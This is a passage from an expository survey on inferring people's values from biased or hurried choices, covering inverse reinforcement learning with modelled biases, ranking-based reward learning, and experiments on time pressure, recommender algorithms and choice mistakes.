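Hyperbolic discounting can explain the walk. The program gives an outcome d steps away the weight 1/(1 + kd), where k is the person's impatience. It also gives each restaurant one value on arrival and another a step later, so food can be tempting now and regretted afterwards. Suppose k = 1 and donuts are worth 12 on arrival and −8 a step later, while the café is worth 0 on arrival and 18 a step later. D1 is two steps from the start, D2 is three, and the café is six.

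| Where Alice is | Donuts at D1 | Donuts at D2 | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12/3 − 8/4 = 2.0 | 12/4 − 8/5 = 1.4 | 18/8 = 2.25 |
| One step from D2 | | 12/2 − 8/3 ≈ 3.3 | 18/6 = 3.0 |

She sets out for the café and then changes her mind, because she is naive and didn't foresee the temptation. We can also infer from her route that, with the other numbers fixed, the café's later value is between 16 and 20. Below 16 she would have gone straight to D1, and above 20 she would have walked past D2. Without discounting, the donuts are worth only 4 in total, so she clearly prefers the café even though she ate donuts.

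The program has to infer k, the values and whether the walker is naive. It starts with a range of possibilities for each and weights every combination by how probable it makes the walk. For Alice, it infers that she is either naive or very erratic. Another walker, Beth, takes a longer route to the café that avoids D2. She may be sophisticated and avoiding temptation. But if the route leads past a noodle shop that happens to be closed, she may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed, so the program gives both explanations some probability.

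In a third example, someone eats donuts twice and goes to the café once, by Beth's long route. A program that does not model time inconsistency infers that this person prefers donuts. Evans and colleagues' program calculates a 59 per cent probability that the person prefers the café, because it treats the detour as evidence of a struggle with temptation.

The study had no true preference to check the program's inference against, so it used human judges. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split. Even close agreement would only have shown that the program's assumptions about people match the judges'. The later studies use a planted goal or an assigned task instead.

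### Learning the planner from data

Evans and colleagues had to write each bias into their program by hand. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner itself. They knew from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that this is impossible without further assumptions, so they assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the true reward is known for some of the tasks (Algorithm 1) or that the person's planning is close to optimal (Algorithm 2).

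The planner is a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and predicts what the demonstrator will do. Once the network predicts well, the program can infer the demonstrator's rewards by adjusting them until the predicted actions match the observed ones.

The tests used random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. They included twelve kinds of simulated demonstrator. One was optimal, and five each had one bias: naive hyperbolic discounting, sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, short-sightedness, overconfidence or underconfidence. The other six were noisy versions of these. Each algorithm received 8,000 demonstrations. Algorithm 1 also received the true rewards for 7,000 of them and had to infer the rest. Algorithm 2 received no true rewards, but its network had first learned to plan from 7,000 simulated demonstrations by an optimal agent.

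Shah and colleagues measured the percentage of the maximum reward that a system would collect if it planned perfectly for the inferred rewards. The figures below are averages over the demonstrators in each group.

| Method | Six demonstrators without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the demonstrator is optimal | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
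| Algorithm 1 (some rewards known) | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Algorithm 2 (no rewards known) | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |

Both algorithms beat both fixed assumptions overall, but most of the gain came from not having to know in advance whether the demonstrator was noisy. An analyst who knew this and chose the matching assumption would average 85.7, less than a point behind Algorithm 2 and about four points behind Algorithm 1. Algorithm 1's lead came mainly from the noisy hyperbolic discounters, where it scored over 98 and the Boltzmann assumption scored between 74 and 78.

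The neural network also planned imprecisely, which lowered the score by more than learning the biases raised it. When the researchers replaced it with an exact planner that assumed the demonstrators acted optimally, the score for the six demonstrators without noise rose to 95.8, even though five of them were biased. Shah and colleagues suggest that ignoring the biases did so little harm because these demonstrators usually reached the best square in the end, and a system that has identified that square can go there and stay. The grids were therefore a fairly easy test of correcting for bias.

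One variant of Algorithm 2 skipped the initial training on optimal behaviour. It predicted the demonstrators' actions in new grids better than any other version, with 72 per cent accuracy for the optimal demonstrator against 64 per cent for the standard version. Yet planning with its inferred rewards earned only 2.6 per cent of the maximum. The algorithm depended on the assumption that people plan almost optimally, but choosing between versions by predictive accuracy would have meant picking the one without that assumption.

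### When a known bias helps

Chan and colleagues found that a flawed demonstrator can be better to learn from than a flawless one, if the observer knows exactly what the flaw is.

They built their demonstrators from the Bellman equation, the standard rule for working out how good a situation is:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

The value V of a situation s is the reward r expected from the best action a, plus γ times the value of the next situation s′. Changing any part of this equation produces a different bias. Replacing the maximum over actions with a Boltzmann rule adds noise to the person's choices. Distorting the probabilities P makes her optimistic, pessimistic or convinced that she controls chance events. Distorting r makes her weigh losses more heavily than gains, and lowering γ makes her short-sighted.

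The researchers ran these demonstrators in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions, and measured how much probability a well-informed observer gave to the true one. For every bias except the distorted view of gains and losses, there was some strength at which the observer learned more from the biased demonstrator than from a perfectly rational one. A moderately strong optimism bias was the most informative.

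In a driving simulation, a short-sighted driver revealed more about her goal than a far-sighted one. The driver has to merge into traffic and has one of four reward functions, which differ in how much she cares about speed. If she plans seven steps ahead, she merges between the same two cars whichever reward function she has, so an observer learns almost nothing about it. If she plans only three steps ahead and cares enough about speed, she swerves off the road to overtake. Identifying one of four equally likely reward functions takes ln 4, or about 1.39, nats of information. The far-sighted driver's behaviour provided 0.004 nats and the short-sighted driver's 0.70, about as much as the answer to one yes-or-no question (ln 2 ≈ 0.69).

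So mistakes are informative when they depend on what the person wants. The film viewer in the earlier proof likewise showed how much less she liked musicals by how often she picked one.

All this requires a correct model of the bias. An observer that treated biased demonstrators as Boltzmann-rational could do worse than one that ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. For example, a short-sighted walker might take a small prize nearby because she hasn't noticed a large one further off. An observer that assumes she saw both will infer that the distant prize isn't worth much more to her.

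A roughly correct model of the demonstrator's bias was often good enough to improve on the Boltzmann assumption. Results were usually better when the observer knew the kind of bias but not its strength, or when it confused two forms of short-sightedness, planning only a few steps ahead and discounting the future steeply. But the observer needed a precise model to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, which would at least tell the observer which bias to expect.

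### Extrapolating from ranked demonstrations

Another way to handle poor demonstrations is to find out which are worse. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called T-REX, which looks for a reward function that explains a ranking. It adds up the inferred reward over each demonstration and applies the Boltzmann rule to the totals. If demonstrations i and j have totals J_i and J_j, the probability that j ranks higher is

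exp(J_j) / (exp(J_i) + exp(J_j))

If two demonstrations have total rewards of 1 and 3, for example, the probability that the second is ranked higher is 0.88. Training adjusts the rewards to make the observed ranking as probable as possible. The hope is that whatever makes the fifth-best demonstration better than the sixth will also show how to improve on the best.

A ranking of the demonstrations rules out some explanations that behaviour alone can't. A reward function that is zero everywhere scores all demonstrations equally, and −R ranks them in the opposite order to R.

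Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari video games, with twelve demonstrations per game from partly trained programs. It beat the best demonstration in seven games. In Breakout it averaged 221 points against a best demonstration of 32, but in Hero it scored zero against a best demonstration of 13,235. Its most impressive result, over 32,000 points against 800 in Q\*bert, was partly luck, because the inferred rewards matched the real score poorly and the program T-REX trained had found a repeatable trick of luring an enemy off the edge of the board.

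The rankings in this test came from the games' true scores, so T-REX received coarse information about the true goal. The researchers also paid online workers to watch pairs of videos and say which showed better play. Six workers voted on each pair, but only 63 to 88 per cent of the resulting comparisons were correct. Using these comparisons, T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. With demonstrations by novice human players, again ranked by the true score, it beat the best player in three of five games.

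In a separate test on a simulated hopping robot, T-REX performed well until random swaps had put about 15 per cent of the pairs in the wrong order. But if the people doing the ranking shared a mistaken idea of good play, T-REX would learn that idea too. Using T-REX for bail would require someone to rank judges' past decisions from worse to better, and that person's own mistakes would affect what it learned.

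D-REX, which Brown, Goo and Niekum published in 2020, produces the ranking automatically. It trains a copy of the demonstrator, adds more and more random actions to the copy's behaviour, and ranks the noisier versions lower. It needs no human ranking, but like Dawid and Skene's method, it relies on the assumption that the demonstrator does better than chance. The assumption is sensible for video games, but the method ranks the demonstrator's systematic errors above random behaviour along with everything she does well.

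### How errors in the model carry over to the reward

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked, as Skalse and Abate did, whether a small error in the model of a person causes only a small error in the inferred reward. They looked for the worst case and for conditions that rule it out.

The worst-case proof applies when actions can vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there is a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose true reward function is far from the inferred one. The error can exceed half the largest squared distance possible between two reward functions. This doesn't depend on the demonstrator acting unusually, since each recorded action is the one that demonstrator was most likely to take.

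In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ describes whether she likes low or high numbers. If the only recorded choice is 0.9, an analyst using a Boltzmann model infers that she likes high numbers. Now suppose the model is right except that people with an extreme liking for low numbers are a billion times more likely than it predicts to pick a number very close to 0.9. If that range is narrow enough, the exception barely changes their overall behaviour. But it makes an extreme liking for low numbers by far the best explanation of 0.9, which is the opposite of what the analyst inferred.

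As Hong and colleagues say, nobody expects a real bias to single out exactly the actions that ended up in the record. They therefore add a condition called strong log-concavity. As the reward parameters change, the logarithm of each action's probability must have a single peak and curve downwards at a rate of at least c. In their illustration, if raising the value of chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must never make her more likely to choose vanilla again. Then

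average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

where D measures how badly the model predicts the person's choices, averaged over the situations she gets into. With c = 0.5 and D = 0.01, the bound is 0.04, which corresponds to an error of about 0.2. Because the bound applies to the squared error, halving the error it allows takes a fourfold reduction in D.

This result is more hopeful than Skalse and Abate's theorems because Hong and colleagues add a condition, assume that the right model would identify the reward uniquely, and measure distance between reward functions differently. The added condition is hard to check because it concerns how a person would act if she wanted something else, and a record contains only what she did with the values she has. Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation task in which the condition fails.

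They then planted biases to test less contrived cases. In one test, a simulated walker could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or carry on past lava to a goal worth more, with a 30 per cent chance of slipping at each step. Some walkers underestimated the chance of slipping and others were short-sighted. In another test, the analyst had to infer where the landing pad was in the video game Lunar Lander from pilots who misjudged the engines' power or were only partly trained. In every case, the error in the inferred reward rose gradually with the mismatch.

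Ten people played Lunar Lander to provide human data. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. The researchers trained a single policy to copy all ten players' games. They then inferred the pad's position using a series of models of the players, ranging from a nearly perfect pilot to this trained policy. The error in the inferred position fell as the model came closer to the trained policy.

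The result is encouraging, but the researchers improved their model by mixing in a copy of the behaviour it was supposed to explain. They could build that copy because they had told the players where to land. Someone studying judges couldn't do the same, because they can't record decisions the judges make under known values. The researchers also pooled ten players into one average player, so the test doesn't show whether the inference would work for any one of them.

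### Later tests with drivers, robots and pedestrians

Since 2025, researchers have applied these ideas to more realistic tasks, and two of the three studies below use real people.

Banerjee and colleagues, whose simulated drivers overlook ice, work on the reverse problem. They give the program the reward function and have it infer the bias. In their model, a driver decides which objects to attend to based on how useful each one is, a small penalty for each object attended to, and a personal tendency to notice or ignore objects of that kind. From 125 trips by each of the 1,000 simulated drivers, the program estimated the tendencies for ice and traffic cones well but did worse with parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers nearly always looked out for them, so the tendency had little effect on the recorded trips.

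The researchers also looked for a case where standard IRL would go wrong. They gave it the true penalties and let it add a bonus for driving on ice between cones, in case the drivers liked doing that. The best-fitting model behaved more erratically than the real driver and sometimes missed the goal. The inattentive driver had crossed two icy patches about equally often, but the model mostly crossed only one of them. A more flexible reward function might have fitted better, but it would still have explained inattention as a liking for ice.

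A larger test simulated 215 drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded by the driverless-car company Waymo. The program could recover the drivers' biases from about 12 minutes of driving per person. The other cars followed paths recorded from real traffic, but the program inferred the simulated drivers' biases with the same model that had generated them.

In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) correct the demonstrations without inferring a reward. Their method, Counter-BC, treats any action within a distance Δ of the demonstrated one as an action the person may have meant. It then searches for the most consistent policy within those limits. For example, if a player hits a puck slightly left of centre once and slightly right of centre another time, the robot can learn to hit it in the middle.

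Twenty people each spent two minutes using a joystick to make a robot arm play air hockey. The researchers pooled the recordings and trained the robot with Counter-BC, plain copying and two other methods for imperfect demonstrations, running each method 50 times. Counter-BC hit the puck significantly more often than all three alternatives and took less time per hit. It moved the arm no more efficiently than one of them, mainly because that method barely moved the arm.

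The designer must choose Δ. If it is zero, Counter-BC is the same as plain copying. If it is too large, the robot may learn a simple but wrong behaviour and do worse than plain copying. Sagheb and Losey advise starting low and raising Δ gradually to improve performance, but this requires a way to measure performance, such as counting hits on a puck. Their simulated teachers also made errors centred on the right action. If all the players had hit the puck too far to the left, the most consistent interpretation of their games would have been that they intended to hit it there.

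Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, study how far ahead people plan. Standard IRL assumes that people add up rewards over the whole future. The new method trains several policies that optimize the same reward function over different numbers of future steps, then learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation. For instance, someone may plan further ahead on an empty pavement than in front of an oncoming car.

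In one task, 52 people guided a figure across a road within 30 seconds, scoring points for progress and losing them for collisions. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a simulated highway. On road layouts and traffic held back from training, the new method correctly predicted the participant's action 64.7 per cent of the time in the crossing task and 71.8 per cent on the highway, compared with 54.9 and 62.9 per cent for a standard IRL method. Plain copying predicted better than both methods, with 68.9 per cent in the crossing task and 79.4 per cent on the highway.

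Better predictions don't establish that the inferred reward is closer to the truth, as Shah and colleagues' experience with Algorithm 2 showed. Kim, Jeong and colleagues compared their reward function with the one standard IRL inferred and found a correlation of about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 on the highway. These correlations were only slightly lower than, or about equal to, those between repeated runs of the same method. So a more realistic planner improved the predictions a lot but changed the inferred values fairly little. The comparison can't show which method's reward was closer to the score participants were playing for.

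As an outside check, the researchers compared the inferred foresight with questionnaire answers. People whose foresight varied less between situations reported more anxiety, but the correlation was weak (−0.30) and no longer statistically significant after adjusting for task score.

### Borrowed biases and borrowed goals

Most of these tests are easier for the method than real use would be. Banerjee and colleagues gave their demonstrators biases of attention, then looked for that same kind of bias. In Chan and colleagues' best results, the observer knew both the kind of bias and its strength. Even Shah and colleagues, who set out to avoid such assumptions, made all their biased demonstrators by altering a standard planning procedure that is also built into the structure of their neural network. The main tests of the 2026 method that keeps every reward function within a declared shortfall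 also used demonstrators whose true goal the researchers had set.

A few tests used harder conditions. Chan and colleagues' observer still did adequately when it mistook one form of short-sightedness for another, and Hong and colleagues' partly trained pilots had no simple bias. In a stricter test, one team would plant the biases and another would try to correct for them without knowing what they were. Real people would probably make even stranger errors, and several kinds at once.

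Experiments with human participants capture real biases, but the researcher supplies the goal in the form of a game score. It is reasonable to treat the score as what a player wants when she crashes a lunar lander, since she almost certainly meant to land it. It is less reasonable when a player in a road-crossing game waits at the kerb longer than the score rewards. She may be misjudging the traffic, or she may dislike near misses more than the game's designer does, and a researcher who treats the score as her true goal has to count both as errors. The score also fixes how much a collision matters compared with a few seconds' delay. On a real road, each person decides that for herself, and a method for learning values would have to infer the weight she gives to each.

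## Experiments comparing hurried and considered choices

When there is no game score to serve as the true goal, researchers can still compare people's hurried choices with the ones they make when they have time to think. If the slower choices are the better guide to what people want, the difference shows how haste distorts a record of their decisions.

### Predicting what people do and inferring what they mean

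Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), some of whom also worked on the 2018 bail study, make the argument for such comparisons in *The Inversion Problem*. They distinguish predicting behaviour from inferring the mental state behind it, such as a preference or an expert's considered opinion. They call the second task an inversion problem and compare it to sonar, which relies on physics to convert an echo's return time into a distance. They think behaviour usually needs a similar conversion, even though it seems to reveal mental states directly.

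One of their examples is a smart pantry that restocks whatever its owner eats. She used to buy only small bags of Doritos, because she finishes any bag in front of her. The pantry correctly predicts that she will finish large bags, so it orders them. A longer record of what she eats would help the pantry predict how many Doritos she will eat, but not estimate how many she wants to eat.

Experts' decisions raise the same problem. A program for reading X-rays usually learns from radiologists' diagnoses, because a more direct measure of the truth is rarely available. Even a biopsy result is often a pathologist's judgement. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research suggesting that radiologists' errors may be up to 25 per cent more common at the end of a shift than at the start. A radiologist who misreads 8 per cent of scans early in a shift might then misread 10 per cent late in it, and the program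 would learn from both sets of diagnoses. Kleinberg and colleagues know of no program for automating medical judgements that accounts for fatigue, and the training data typically don't include the hours worked.

If the program always outputs the most likely diagnosis, it will remove most of the random slips that fatigue causes. But if tired radiologists overlook the same faint shadows, and most readings of those scans come from tired radiologists, the program will learn to overlook them too.

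Recording the hours worked would let the program predict what a radiologist would say about any scan at the start of her shift. The data would show that her diagnoses change as the shift goes on, but the designer would still have to assume that her early diagnoses are her real opinion. Few people would dispute that assumption when the cause is fatigue, though it is less obvious that people's unhurried choices show what they really want.

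### Choosing films against the clock

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested whether hurry adds a bias that a recommender system then learns. They recruited people online and asked each to choose four films from a list of 42, shown three at a time. The reward was a link to watch one of them. Each film came with a real review and the name of a person who had supposedly recommended it, such as "Amanda A." The researchers picked names that signal race and gender and assigned them at random. They told some participants that they had only 5 minutes and showed them a clock counting down in milliseconds. They told the others that they had plenty of time, 15 minutes, and showed them a slower clock.

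Assigning the names at random partly makes up for the lack of a ground-truth measure of what viewers value. A random name is unrelated to the film, so choosing a film because of its name doesn't help a viewer find one she will like.

The first experiment had 981 participants with roughly the racial mix of the US population. The second had 753, all white men. A recommender counted as "own-group" if they shared the participant's race or gender, so for the white men the out-group consisted of women with Black- or Hispanic-sounding names.

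For each experiment, the researchers trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones, using data from 70 per cent of the participants. Both algorithms then ranked films for the remaining 30 per cent.

| Advantage of own-group films | Unrushed | Rushed |
|---|---|---|
| Choices, 981 people | 0.9 points | 3.0 points |
| Algorithm's ranking, same experiment | 1.0 places | 2.7 places |
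| Choices, 753 white men | 0.8 points | 0.5 points |
| Algorithm's ranking, same experiment | 1.9 places | 3.3 places |

Points are percentage points in the chance of choosing a film. The figures come from the paper's regressions, and its text gives slightly different values for the first row, 1.4 and 3.1. In the first experiment, hurry widened the gap in people's choices by more than chance would easily explain. Hurry had no such clear effect among the white men, and neither their rushed gap nor their unrushed gap was distinguishable from zero. Yet the algorithm trained on their rushed choices favoured own-group names more than the one trained on their unrushed choices.

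The time pressure was fairly mild. In the first experiment, the rushed participants took 3.8 minutes on average and the others took 5.7. Some participants still felt the pressure, including one who said the clock reminded them of the stress of playing a Zelda video game.

The gap could have an explanation other than prejudice. Tastes in films differ somewhat by race and gender, so a viewer might reasonably expect someone of her own race or gender to recommend films she will enjoy. Agan and colleagues reply that the name would then also matter to people with time to think, and that it didn't. But people with time can read the reviews, whereas one rushed participant complained of being unable to read any of the recommendations. For such a person, the name is one of the few clues left. Hurry may therefore have made people rely more on a weak clue without bringing out any prejudice they would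 disown.

Agan (2025) registered a larger repeat, planned for July 2025, under the same title, *Automating Automaticity*. It consists of two experiments with 1,600 white men each. One compares no time pressure with a 5-minute limit, and the other compares no time pressure with a 1-minute limit. The team added the 1-minute limit because they didn't know how fast people have to go before they choose automatically (AEA RCT Registry, 2025). Each experiment can detect a difference of 2.1 percentage points, the same as the effect of hurry in the original experiment, so it could easily miss a smaller one. The registry entry lists no results. In April 2026, EconPapers, an index of economics research, still listed the 2023 study only as a working paper.

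### How an algorithm spreads and magnifies a bias

Agan and colleagues use a simple model of choice. Let u be the value of an item to a user, and let g be 1 if the item comes from an out-group member and 0 if it comes from an own-group member. The probability that the user engages with it is

P(engages) = exp(v) / (1 + exp(v)), where v = u × (1 − b × g)

The bias b is larger when people choose quickly. When u = 1, a user engages with an own-group item 73 per cent of the time. She engages with an equally valuable out-group item 71 per cent of the time if b is 0.1, and 65 per cent if b is 0.4.

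Taken literally, this formula gives the wrong result for items chosen less than half the time. Their u is negative, so the bias moves v closer to zero and makes them more likely to be chosen. Participants chose fewer than one in five of the films they saw, so the formula predicts that they would favour the out-group. Subtracting a fixed penalty from u would avoid this problem, and the rest of the argument depends only on the bias counting against the out-group.

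An algorithm can't observe how a user will respond to a new item, so it uses the average response to similar items. This can spread a bias from some users to others. Suppose half of the users choose 20 per cent of own-group items and 10 per cent of out-group items, while the other half choose 20 per cent of both. An algorithm that can't tell these users apart predicts that everyone will choose 20 per cent of own-group items and 15 per cent of out-group items. It then ranks out-group items lower for everyone, including the users who treated both groups alike. In the same way, a bias against some out-group posts can lower the ranking of all of them.

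Averaging can also magnify a bias. Click rates vary for many reasons that the algorithm can't observe, and this variation partly hides a small gap between groups. The algorithm's predictions average out that variation. In one of the paper's simulations, own-group items have a click rate 1 percentage point higher on average. Under its settings, a randomly chosen own-group item has a higher actual click rate than a randomly chosen out-group item 56 per cent of the time, but a higher predicted click rate 76 per cent of the time. If the algorithm knew only which group each item came from, it would rank every own-group item first, however small the gap. It would exaggerate a small preference in the same way even if users endorsed that preference.

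Agan and colleagues also use averaging to explain why the algorithms trained on the white men's choices showed a clear bias when the choices themselves did not. They say that averaging removes noise and so makes a bias easier to detect, but this explanation is less convincing. In their simulation, a regression predicts clicks from the group and one other feature. The average gap between groups in its predictions exactly equals the gap in the clicks, including any part that arose by chance. Only the spread around the averages shrinks, by a factor of about five. As a result, a standard test would report a significant gap about 70 per cent of the time even if the groups didn't differ at all.

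The algorithms in the experiment were more complicated than this regression, but the same worry applies. Each algorithm trained on the white men's choices had data from fewer than 300 people, and the significance tests don't show whether a different sample of that size would have produced the same gap. The algorithms did favour own-group names, which would matter to anyone who used them, but this is weak evidence that hurry was the cause.

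A third experiment tested how a biased ranking affects people's choices. All 757 participants were white men choosing under time pressure. Some saw the films in random order, and others saw them ranked by the algorithm trained on the earlier white men's rushed choices. This algorithm ranked own-group films 8.3 places higher on average, about the same boost it gave to films in a viewer's favourite genre. The own-group advantage in choices was 3.5 percentage points larger with the algorithm's ranking than with the random order. Part of this difference may have arisen because participants who saw the algorithm's ranking were told that it reflected what they would like most.

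### Two Facebook algorithms

In 2020, Agan and colleagues looked for the same pattern on Facebook. They audited News Feed, which ranks posts from a user's friends, and People You May Know, which suggests new friends. They reasoned that people react to posts quickly but think harder about whom to add as a friend. In a survey of 300 people, respondents described adding friends as more deliberate, but only by 0.22 standard deviations on a combined index.

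In the US, 662 users shared their screens with an interviewer on a video call. They rated every post by a friend among the first 60 in their feed from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"), while the interviewer noted the poster's apparent race. Of these, 436 also went through 60 friend suggestions. In India, the researchers recruited 200 users and recorded religion instead of race. The table shows how much higher Facebook ranked own-group members than out-group members with the same rating. Standard errors are in brackets.

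| Own-group advantage, in places | News Feed | People You May Know |
|---|---|---|
| US, same race | 1.19 (0.21) | −0.24 (0.22) |
| India, same religion | 1.11 (0.40) | 0.15 (0.35) |

In the US News Feed, coming from someone of the user's race raised a post about as much as an increase of 0.7 standard deviations in how much the user wanted to see it. Users gave own-group and out-group posts similar ratings on average, so their stated wishes don't explain the gap. The gap is only about one place in 60. Kleinberg and colleagues overstate it when they write that Muslim friends' posts are "much lower in the feed" for Hindu users.

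Closeness might explain part of the gap if users are closer to friends of their own race and Facebook promotes posts from close friends. Agan and colleagues asked some users how they knew each poster and found a gap of 1.16 places among posts from non-relatives. This makes family ties an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out close friendship.

The contrast between the two algorithms is harder to interpret than the News Feed gap. Users rated posts by how much they wanted to see them, but rated suggested friends by how well they knew them. Most people know someone they wouldn't want as a friend, so equal familiarity doesn't mean equal preference. News Feed also ranks recent posts from existing friends, while People You May Know ranks people the user has yet to add. And the audit only compared positions within the first 60 suggestions, so it wouldn't detect a bias in who gets suggested at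 all.

The apparent lack of bias in People You May Know is also uncertain. For the US participants, the estimate rules out an own-group advantage of more than 0.19 places. But these participants were young and disproportionately female, Asian and university-educated. When the researchers reweighted the sample to match the US population, the estimate changed to 0.35 places with a standard error of 0.45, so an advantage as large as the one in News Feed is within the margin of error. In India, the data can't rule out an advantage of up to 0.84 places.

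### Learning from slower choices

These results suggest that algorithms should be trained on slower choices. In the laboratory, doing so reduced but did not eliminate the own-group advantage in the ranking, which fell from 2.7 to 1.0 places in the first experiment and from 3.3 to 1.9 among the white men. The researchers compared how the algorithms treated names, so the results don't show whether viewers would have enjoyed the films more.

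Online platforms usually can't observe the same choice with and without a rush, but they record several kinds of behaviour. Agan and colleagues cite a New York Times report that TikTok ranks videos by a weighted average of predicted likes, comments and viewing time. Commenting probably takes more thought than letting a video play. Agan and colleagues suggest using surveys to measure how automatic each behaviour is, then extrapolating from the more and less automatic ones to what users would choose deliberately.

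The estimate of what users would choose after full deliberation depends on how their bias is assumed to shrink as behaviour becomes less automatic. Suppose own-group posts lead by 6 percentage points in likes and 4 in comments, and that liking scores 3 and commenting 2 on a scale of automaticity where 0 is fully deliberate. If the lead keeps falling by 2 points per step, it reaches zero at 0, and haste accounts for all of it. If each step removes half as much as the one before, a lead of 2.5 points remains at 0 and would count as something users want. Both curves fit the two observations. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that data can't settle which is right, and say that doing so would take a mathematical model of automatic behaviour, of a kind psychology rarely provides.

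Agan and colleagues also propose asking a small sample of users what they want to see. The platform could learn which kinds of post get more or fewer clicks than those answers would predict, and adjust everyone's rankings accordingly. This method requires no extrapolation, but it assumes that the answers are unbiased.

The answers may instead reflect what people think is respectable. Agan and colleagues reply that participants didn't know the study was about race, and that none of the 50 they asked about its purpose mentioned race. They add that to hide a preference, participants would have had to keep a running tally across 60 posts. They also see no reason the desire to look good would distort answers about News Feed but not about People You May Know.

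The first reply makes deliberate concealment unlikely. But a user who wants to seem fair can rate each out-group friend's post a little generously without keeping a tally, and users gave their ratings while an interviewer listened. The comparison with People You May Know doesn't rule this out, because users there only said how familiar someone was, and few people would feel pressure to distort that answer.

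Deliberate choices can carry prejudice too. A judge may think about a defendant for an hour and still overestimate the danger he poses because of the defendant's race. Agan and colleagues accept this and say they are studying only the extra bias that comes from choosing automatically. They call deliberate decisions "preferences" for convenience and grant that nobody can definitively know a person's true preferences. On this view, learning from slower choices removes one source of error but leaves the prejudice that survives reflection.

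Kleinberg and colleagues note that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones, sometimes substantially, when the situation is predictable and people have had practice. If a radiologist's first impressions are more accurate than her second thoughts, a program trained on the second thoughts would perform worse. A designer therefore needs evidence beyond a record of fast and slow choices to know whether reflection helps with a particular kind of decision.

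Some corrections need a much weaker assumption than treating deliberate choice as the standard. People tend to click on search results near the top of the page even when a lower one is better. Researchers measured this habit with eye-tracking, and search engines improved their rankings by correcting for it. The correction assumes that a result's position doesn't affect how useful it is, which is easy to accept. Some of the researchers who treat deliberate choice as the standard have since gone further. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) proposes using algorithms as "thought partners" to help people reach their most considered judgements, which makes it more important to know whether those judgements should be the standard.

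## Asking people which of their choices were mistakes

Researchers can ask people which of their choices were mistakes. The answers provide evidence that a record of choices lacks, such as which films people regretted picking under time pressure. Something must be added to the record, because any values can fit any behaviour if the planner, the process that turns values into choices, is free to vary. Most experiments that ask people about their mistakes use gambles, because researchers can state the prizes and odds exactly and write down the principles that people break.

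### Savage's second thoughts

In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais asked Leonard Savage, an American statistician who had built a theory of rational choice, to choose between gambles A and B, and then between gambles C and D. Savage later described the gambles as draws from 100 numbered tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
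| B | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage picked A over B and D over C, as many people do. A guarantees a fortune, while D offers five times C's prize at slightly worse odds. But these choices violate his own theory. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so under what Savage called the sure-thing principle, they shouldn't affect either choice. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. After looking at the tickets, Savage switched from D to C and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought there had been no error, and that a reasonable person could give special weight to certainty.

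In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would agree with Savage. They gave 29 people similar choices with imaginary money, showed them an argument against whatever pattern they had chosen, and let them choose again. The most common pattern was still to break the principle. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) reports that later experiments with real payments confirmed the result.

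In one of these, 60 of 147 people broke the principle at first, and 61 did after reading the arguments. The totals are close because similar numbers of people switched in each direction. Of the 60, 32 switched to obeying the principle after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who had obeyed it, 33 switched to breaking it after reading Allais's. Most of those who had first picked the equivalent of B and C, a pattern that neither man defended, came to agree with Savage. So people respond to reasons, but many would have judged their own choices differently if they had read the other argument.

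### Letting people pick the rules

Slovic and Tversky presented a principle to their participants only as it applied to one problem. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked people which principles they wanted to follow. They define a mistake as a violation that someone would not maintain once she understood the principle and what her choices implied.

Their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, first saw rules drawn as coloured circles that stood for unspecified gambles. For each rule, they decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. Six rules were standard principles of decision theory, and six were their opposites, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A", included to catch people who would accept any rule an experimenter offered. The participants then made 33 choices between gambles,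 many of which had led people to break the standard principles in earlier experiments. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and their choices. They could drop the rule, change the choices, do both or do nothing. Any of these decisions might determine their pay, depending on a roll of dice.

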